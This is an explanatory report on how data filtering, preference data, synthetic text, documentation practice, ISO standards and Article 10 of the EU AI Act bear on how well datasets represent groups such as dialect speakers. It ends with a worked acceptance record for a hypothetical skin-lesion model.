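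FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested, though datasets that specialists designed for a single language sometimes did better still. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but in 70% of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The number of languages therefore overstates the dataset's diversity, because a model could learn little from it about how speakers of most of those languages talk to a doctor or a friend.

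### Whose writing the filters remove

Much of the early evidence about filters and dialect concerns C4, a collection of English text from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a C4 filter that removed every document containing a word from a banned list, which a search engine had used to keep offensive words out of its autocomplete suggestions. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

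They also used a program that estimates a text's dialect from its words. The rule had removed 42% of the documents the program classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

Later work supports the direction of this finding but casts doubt on its size. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same program to find African American Language in C4, then asked three native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. So the figure of 42% partly measures the removal of text that is not African American English. But according to a different program, which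 detects grammatical features such as the missing "is" in "he at home", every feature tracked became rarer after the rule was applied.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on another web collection. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The researchers had used the unreliable program to choose the texts, so this result also needs caution. Across 12 training collections, the program found African American Language in at most 0.18% of documents.

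Restoring everything the filters removed would not solve the problem. Of the texts in filtered C4 that the native speakers thought contained the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements from company accounts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the program had picked out shared a phrase of at least roughly six words with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. Builders who want natural speech may have to collect it from people who agree to supply it.

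Filters can also favour some places and social classes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. It gives high scores to text that resembles the first group. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

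Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Other factors being equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about seven percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local house prices added only one point, and all the measured traits together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

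The filter's scores also had little to do with other ideas of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, and prize-winning plays and poetry scored below amateur fan fiction. They concluded that no collection of text is truly general-purpose. Their study measured the filter's scores and did not test trained models, so it shows which writing such a filter would tend to exclude, but not how much worse a model would become for the people whose writing is excluded.

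### Benchmark gains and cultural losses in image data

Research on images comes closer to measuring that harm, because it compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to match pictures with captions. Developers often train such models only on pairs with English captions. The researchers compared this with training on pairs from around the world, with captions either in their original languages or machine-translated into English. Every model saw 10 billion pairs during training.

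| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, original languages | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: common objects | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO: finding the right caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing a picture's country, 25 examples per country | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

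The English filter improved results on the two standard benchmarks, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, but worsened the other results. Models trained only on English captions sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. The English-only model identified household objects correctly 29.9% of the time for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

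Removing the filter produced only part of this improvement. With the original captions, removing it hardly changed the result for household objects, and more than half the gain on landmarks came from translating the captions. The tests used English names, so a model that had learnt a landmark's name in Persian got no credit for it.

A developer who checked only ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the English filter was an improvement. Benchmarks influence which filters developers keep, so a group missing from the benchmarks can easily disappear from the training data too.

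The same pattern appeared in Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' much larger collection. They selected 5 billion English image-caption pairs with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches its caption. This filter gave the best results on Western benchmarks but worse results on tests of cultural diversity than an unfiltered English sample of the same size. A filter trained on multilingual data had a similar drawback.

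More unfiltered data improved results that filtering had made worse. With the same amount of training, a model trained on 100 billion different pairs correctly identified where 41.7% of the household pictures came from, compared with 35.9% for one trained on 10 billion pairs ten times each. Results on Western benchmarks barely changed. But larger datasets did not remove biases found across the web. When Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had their models label random ImageNet pictures as "male" or "female", the models assigned "male" about 85% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

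### Selecting for quality and variety together

If one filter removes too much of a useful kind of text, builders can choose that kind separately. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that a popular quality filter for web text kept too little computer code. The paper's own method favours documents that are unlike the rest. In its standard form, a document's leverage score is

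$$\ell_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

where $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing document $i$, and the rows of $X$ are the lists for all the documents. Suppose a collection has 90 news articles and 10 pieces of code, and the lists record only which kind each document is. Every article scores 1/90 and every piece of code 1/10. Sampling in proportion to these scores would give equal amounts of each on average.

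Leverage scores don't distinguish useful rare text from gibberish, because both are unlike other text. The paper's best overall results came from combining both approaches, with 70% quality-filtered web text and 30% code chosen for diversity. This worked because somebody had noticed that code was missing, but a developer who never measures results for a dialect has no reason to add that dialect back.

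Some evidence also supports strict filtering. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models that made several passes over a small, carefully filtered set beat models that made one pass over a larger, less filtered one. The gains continued even after seven passes. Builders with limited text may therefore do better to repeat good documents than to add poor ones. But the gains were on benchmarks and in following instructions, and Pouget and colleagues' results show that benchmark scores can rise while models get worse for some groups.

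Filtering by a quality score can also fail to help. *FineVision* (2025) tested scores made by prompting a model to rate image-and-text data on four aspects of quality. Keeping only data above a chosen score was not a useful filter for any of the four. The paper's conclusion covers only its own simple scores, but it is a good reason to train a small model with and without each filter before trusting the filter.

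### Data about what people prefer

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a much smaller dataset can then teach it which answers people like. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score $r$, commonly on the assumption that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

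After people score a chatbot's answers, developers adjust it to produce higher-scoring ones, so the tone and judgements in its answers depend on who the raters were. Early groups of raters were small. OpenAI, for example, used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Suppose 80% of people in one country prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, but only 30% do in another. If 90% of raters come from the first country, raters choose the blunt answer 75% of the time, and it scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the tactful one. With equal numbers from each country, they choose it 55% of the time and the gap falls to 0.2. The blunt answer still scores higher, so a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will be blunt with everybody. A wider pool of raters can change which answer scores higher, but serving both countries well requires scores that also depend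 on who is asking.

Recent datasets draw on a wider range of people. PRISM, released in 2024, records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with survey answers about their backgrounds. Community Alignment, released in 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Its makers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Raters can't show that they prefer a different approach if both answers take the same one, so the makers deliberately generated answers that differed from each other.

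Builders don't always know who their raters are. Speaking of labellers in general, some curators told Zhao and colleagues that they had hired through companies that kept the labellers' identities or pay confidential. Even when builders know a rater's background, one person can't represent a whole group. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed no better than chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes, and only slightly better than chance on whether a model should write such text.

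People may also want a model to understand language that they don't want it to write. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A training set may therefore need plenty of text in a dialect so that the model can understand its speakers, while the preference data trains it to reply in another dialect.

### Text written by models

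Web data contained machine-written text before chatbots became popular. The largest source in C4 is Google's patent website, which uses machine translation. Dodge and colleagues found that over 10% of the site's patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, though applicants may have supplied some of the translations.

The main worry is that models trained on other models' output will lose variety. One practitioner in Gopinath and colleagues' study feared that models would learn from their own output, and called such text "silver data" at best. The researchers connect this fear with "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train repeatedly on text from earlier models.

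Chance alone can cause some of this loss. Suppose 1% of texts are in a dialect, and each new model learns from 100 texts that the previous model wrote in the same proportions. The chance that the first 100 include none in the dialect is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and once the dialect is gone, later models can't recover it. Large languages have far more than 100 documents, so the same process would take much longer. But 642 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script have no more than 100 documents. Keeping the original human texts in every round prevents a complete loss, although a flood of generated text can still make the dialect's share very small.

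Machine-written captions can also help. When Pouget and colleagues used captions machine-translated into English, accuracy on landmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.5%. The pictures and the facts in the captions still came from people around the world, and translation made them easier to use in English tests. However, accuracy at finding captions on COCO fell slightly.

Generating new examples from existing ones is less promising, as it was for the archive's 20 cancers from group C. One of Zhao and colleagues' curators agreed that synthetic data might fill some gaps but said "it's still the same underlying data distribution". Builders can label machine-written text as such and use the Vendi Score, or simple counts for each dialect and subject, to compare its variety with that of the human text.

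### One broad dataset or later adaptation

Developers can try to serve everyone with one broad dataset, or train a general model and then adapt it to particular users with a smaller dataset. Pouget and colleagues compared several ways of combining English-only data with worldwide translated data.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
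| Worldwide for five-sixths of training, then English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English for five-sixths of training, then worldwide | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Both throughout, five parts English to one worldwide | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Both throughout, in equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Training on worldwide data first and then on English data scored two points higher on landmarks than training on English data alone, with practically no loss on ImageNet. Two points is only about 30 of the 1,542 landmark pictures, so the result suggests a gain but doesn't establish it. The reverse order gave a similar result on landmarks but lost about two points on ImageNet. Mixing the two equally throughout training was the best compromise, keeping most of the gain on landmarks and losing less than one point on ImageNet.

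These results favour starting with a broad dataset. A short adaptation shifted the model strongly towards the data used last, but the English-first model was still three points behind the worldwide model on landmarks. Most organisations that adapt a model can't repeat its pretraining, so they depend on what its original builders included.

However, Pouget and colleagues found that adapting a model later often took less than a twelfth of the training needed for a new one. Adaptation also gives builders a definite group of users and a purpose to judge the data against, which a general-purpose dataset lacks. FineWeb2's comparison with datasets designed by language specialists also suggests that this focus helps, because local knowledge sometimes beat a pipeline built to work for every language.

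Suppose the family-doctor service wants a chatbot that reads patients' messages and decides which are urgent. It could never collect enough text to train a language model from scratch, so it would start with a general-purpose one. Before adapting the model, the service should test it on messages from its own patients, including those who write in dialect or a second language, with urgency labels from its doctors. If the model misses urgent messages from one group more often than from others, the service should collect more examples from that group, both urgent and routine, and keep some of them back for another test.

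## Recording the judgement and meeting standards and law

Before the family-doctor service uses a model, its managers, patients or a regulator may want to know why the builders thought the data was good enough. They can check that reasoning only if the builders wrote it down. "The model found 88% of cancers in group C" means little to somebody who doesn't know how many cancers were in the test, what target the builders set, or whether they set it after seeing the result.

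### What an outsider needs

A useful record starts with the statement of use, because every other entry depends on it. For each measure, it includes the formula, the data behind the result, the threshold for a pass, who set that threshold, and when. A threshold of 85% tests nothing if the service chose it after seeing a result of 86%, so the record needs the date. It also needs the name, because a threshold is a judgement about acceptable harm, and a developer with a deadline may accept more missed cancers than a patient would. The record ends with the known gaps and the uses that the builders have ruled out because of them.

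The best-known template for such a record is datasheets for datasets. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), trace it to the documents that come with electronic components. The template's questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, use, distribution and maintenance. For example, a dataset's makers describe how they identified demographic groups and how much they paid the people who collected the data.

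Knowing where data came from can reveal faults that counting examples would miss. Heger and colleagues cite a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learnt to recognise the metal tokens each hospital placed in its scans. Pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others, so the tokens predicted the label in the training data but were no help at a new hospital. A table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have shown this risk.

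Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add questions about purpose, sampling and evaluation. Makers name the target population and the intended use. They state whether they aimed for reflection or coverage, and describe their sampling method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They then judge whether the data is good enough for that aim and list its known limits. The evaluation has to match the aim, so makers who wanted coverage shouldn't judge the result by a measure of reflection.

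### How practitioners fill in the forms

Heger and colleagues had 14 practitioners at one large technology company each answer the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and afterwards. The participants thought documentation was useful, especially for finding datasets and getting started with them. But they concentrated on whether a dataset was approved for use, and gave less thought to whether anybody should use it or what might go wrong. They didn't connect the questions with the harms the questions were meant to prevent.

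They were also unsure how much detail to give, and typically didn't ask for help with questions they couldn't answer. Some worked with data that arrived continuously and couldn't tell what counted as "the dataset".

The exercise was harder than ordinary use would be, because participants got every question at once in a Word document, without guidance on when to answer each one. Heger and colleagues say it was not an evaluation of datasheets, but it suggests that builders need prompts that link a fact to its consequences. For instance, a builder who enters "20 cancers from group C" could be required to write down what happens to a patient in that group if the model is wrong.

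The participants wanted more automation, but the template's designers had kept the answers manual so that people would think about them. A sensible compromise is to have a script update the counts and a named person write the thresholds, gaps and forbidden uses.

### The international standard for data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-2 offers a common vocabulary for these records. It lists 23 data quality characteristics. Five, such as accuracy and completeness, belong to the data itself. Nine, such as accessibility and portability, depend partly or wholly on the computer system. The other nine are additions, including relevance, timeliness and, as separate characteristics, balance, diversity and representativeness.

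A measure in the standard consists of basic quantities, called quality measure elements, and a calculation that combines them. For group C's share of the archive, the elements are the group's 100 photographs and the archive's 10,000, and the calculation divides the first by the second to give 1%. A data quality requirement pairs a property of the data with acceptance criteria, which can be numbers or descriptions and depend on how and where people will use the data. The final report sets out the requirements, the chosen characteristics and measures, the results, and whether the data meets the requirements.

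Each organisation that follows ISO/IEC 5259-2 selects its own characteristics and measures, so two companies could both follow the standard and accept data of very different quality. Following it is therefore no evidence that a test set has enough cancers from group C. The standard isn't free, so builders should write out any formula they take from it for readers who haven't bought a copy.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition. CEN, a European standards body, approved it without changing the text on 18 May 2025. The national standards bodies of 34 countries had until November 2025 to adopt it.

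### Choosing measures for medical data

The METRIC framework covers the same topics for medicine. To create it, Schwabe and colleagues screened 2,362 studies, kept 62, and found 383 terms for aspects of data quality. They reduced these to 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The framework is meant only for judging a dataset against a known purpose, and it lists what to examine but not how to measure it.

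Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, supply the measures, 60 of them, for the 14 dimensions that builders can assess mostly with numbers. (They count 26 dimensions in the whole framework, where the earlier paper counted 15.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick the dimensions that matter most for the intended use and its risks.
2. Follow a decision tree for each one. The tree for accuracy of measurement, for example, begins with whether a ground truth exists. If it does, the builder can compare the measurements with it. If not, the tree leads to measures of noise.
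3. Read the card for each suggested measure, which gives its definition, range, requirements and pitfalls. If the tree suggests several, start with those that take the least computing.
4. Record the reasons for the choice, the settings, any thresholds, and how often to measure again.

The card for entropy shows why builders shouldn't skip the third step. A low value is good when entropy describes measurement errors, because the errors are predictable, but a high value can be good when it describes biological diversity. If a record gives only "entropy: 0.31", the reader can't tell whether that value is good.

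Becker and colleagues tried the procedure on PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, and on versions they had altered to change the mix of sexes, recording devices or diagnoses. They call the work a first step. Detecting such a change is easier than deciding how large a change would harm patients, which whoever sets the threshold must still do.

They also object to the common practice of judging data by how well a model performs. A high score may mean only that the test data is as unrepresentative as the training data. Adding rare cases can also lower the average score while making a model more useful. The family-doctor service should therefore report measures of the data alongside the model's results.

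### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

European Union law will require some of these judgements. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, and its Article 10 covers their data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the main quality requirements of Article 10 unchanged.

The central requirement is in paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These requirements all depend on the system's intended purpose.

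A system's **intended purpose** includes what the provider (the organisation that puts the system on the market) promises in its instructions and sales materials, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the provider promised results "for every skin tone" in a brochure, it couldn't excuse a shortage of group C photographs by pointing to a technical document that described a narrower use.

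The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and doesn't specify whether it means reflection or coverage. It also doesn't mention class balance or diversity by name. It requires "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A training set with extra cancers from group C could therefore be acceptable if the builders can explain why the system's purpose requires them. Datasets can also meet the requirements in combination, so phone pictures could make up for some of the archive's gaps.

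The words "to the best extent possible" qualify both freedom from errors and completeness. In its own summary, printed above the legal text, the Commission omits these words and calls for data that is "free of errors", though it warns that its summaries aren't binding. Nobody could meet that standard with 10,000 photographs. Builders can more realistically defend a dataset with an audited error rate and an explanation of what they did to lower it and why they stopped there. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu makes clear that the requirement also covers labels.

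Paragraph 4 covers the setting where a system will be used, and paragraph 2 lists the practices builders must follow. The table shows what the skin-lesion model's builders might write for each.

| Part of Article 10 | Subject | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Design choices | Trained on the whole archive without balancing the classes |
| 2(b) | Origin and original purpose of the data | A specialist hospital photographed lesions to treat its patients |
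| 2(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Who labelled the photographs, and how many each filter removed from each group |
| 2(d) | Assumptions about what the data measures | "Cancer" means a laboratory result, not a doctor's suspicion |
| 2(e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | The test needs 139 cancers from each group, and the archive has 20 from group C |
| 2(f) and (g) | Finding and reducing bias | Sensitivity for each group, and extra cancers from the smaller groups |
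| 2(h) | Gaps, and how to address them | No phone pictures or ordinary moles, so the service's doctors will supply them |
| 4 | Geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | Consulting rooms, doctors' phones, and doctors' habits in choosing lesions |

Point (f) applies especially to systems whose outputs affect their future inputs. The skin-lesion model would be such a system if doctors began to photograph more harmless moles because they trusted it. Under paragraph 6, these rules apply only to the test data when developers build a high-risk system without training a model.

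### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Builders need to know who belongs to each group to compare them, but EU law gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin and some other traits. The AI Act makes an exception for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it from providers of high-risk systems to the providers and users of any AI system or model. The Commission wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators restored the stricter wording.

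Anyone who relies on the exception must also comply with data-protection law and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
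- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The service has a good argument that it meets the first condition, because synthetic cancers don't narrow the margin of error for real patients in group C. The fourth condition could be awkward if the service wants a partner hospital to share photographs labelled with skin tone. The hospital might avoid this problem by testing the model itself and sending back only the totals. Because of the deletion rule, the service should save the group counts and results before it deletes the individual entries.

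### Dates and unfinished standards

Article 10 doesn't yet apply. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, now have until 2 December 2027. Those that fall under EU product law, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The skin-lesion model would have this later deadline if it needed an outside assessment as a medical device.

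The rules could change for such a model. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 10. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exception for sensitive data already applies, so builders can use such data to look for bias while they prepare.

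A provider can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 5259-2 has been adopted as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create this presumption. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286, a standard on companies' quality management, gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026.

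prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, is the most important standard for Article 10. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Work began in September 2024, and it was still a draft project in August 2026. For now, builders can consult CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that maps the relevant laws and international standards.

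To save time, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards that get a positive response in public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation will wait for the next edition. A flaw that a commenter spots in a measure of representativeness could therefore remain in the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

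The US FDA's 2026 order on optical skin devices lists patient traits that manufacturers must test, such as age and skin type, while Article 10 leaves the choice of groups to the provider. An inspector can check a list more easily, but a manufacturer who tested only the listed traits could overlook something like the make of phone.

### An acceptance record for the skin-lesion model

Suppose the family-doctor service has trained its model and built its test data. The main test set has 10,000 phone pictures, including 200 cancers, in the proportions found among the service's patients. Partner hospitals have supplied phone pictures of another 110 cancers from group B and 40 from group C. The service set every requirement in the table before training.

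| Subject | Requirement | Set by | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | In the main test set, each group's share is 0.8 to 1.2 times its share of patients | Statistician | 0.98 to 1.03 | Pass |
| Coverage | At least 139 test cancers from each group | Statistician | A: 160, B: 140, C: 50 | C fails |
| Label cleanliness | A laboratory result for every cancer, and at most 0.5% of "benign" labels wrong | Pathologist | All confirmed; no errors in 600 "benign" labels, so an upper bound of 0.5% | Pass |
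| Class balance | At least 100 training examples of each main cancer type | Developers | The rarest type has 130 | Pass |
| Population diversity | At least 500 test pictures from each phone model in use | Developers | Six models pass; the seventh has 40 pictures | Seventh phone fails |
| Sensitivity | At least 85% in each group, with the whole 95% confidence interval above 85% | Doctors and patients | A: 94% (89–97%), B: 93% (87–96%), C: 88% (76–94%) | C fails |
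| Calibration | Average predicted risk within 0.3 percentage points of the cancer rate | Statistician | 2.1% predicted, 2.0% observed | Pass |

The service releases the model for groups A and B, on the six phones that passed, to help family doctors decide whom to refer. It rules out using the model at home by patients, in the hospital, or as the only reason to reassure somebody. For group C, doctors still rely on their own judgement. The model processes group C's photographs in shadow mode, which means nobody acts on its outputs. The service will hold a review after two years, or sooner if the phones or patients change.

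Group C failed because the evidence was weak. The model found 44 of the group's 50 cancers (88%), which is above 85%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 76%. Reaching 139 cancers would take another 89 from the partner hospitals. If the model still found 88% of all 139, the lower end of the interval would be about 81%, and group C would fail again. To pass, the model would have to find at least 127 of the 139.

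The restriction has drawbacks. Doctors have to judge which group a patient belongs to, and the record should include an instruction to treat doubtful cases as group C. Patients in that group are protected from a poorly tested model but miss any benefit it brings. The service should therefore set a date for the next test and name the person responsible for it, because a temporary exclusion could otherwise last for years.

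### What a record cannot show

A pass shows that the data met a threshold, but the threshold may have been a poor choice. The pathologist's threshold allowed an error rate of 0.5% among "benign" labels, which was too loose for such a rare disease. The main test set has 9,800 of those labels, so about 49 of them could be mislabelled cancers, compared with only 200 known cancers. The model found 187 of the 200, or 94%. If it also missed all 49 mislabelled cancers, its true sensitivity would be 75%. Readers can work this out only because the record includes the counts.

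A record also cannot guarantee that data is representative. If nobody at the service had thought to record the phone model, the table would have shown one fewer failure, but the trained model would have been no safer. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard consider representativeness practically impossible to guarantee when there are many traits or the builders have limited knowledge of the population. They recommend testing on several datasets and on data from actual use.

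The photographs are private, so most readers can check the arithmetic but have to trust the labels. The service could let an independent reviewer recalculate the results and have specialists reread a sample of the photographs. The review should happen before the service deletes its sensitive data, because nobody can repeat the comparison between groups without that data.

The service's doctors may not follow the decisions in the record. Usage logs would show whether they were using the model on the seventh phone. Checking whether they were using it on patients in group C would be harder, because the service would have to look at a sample of the photographs.
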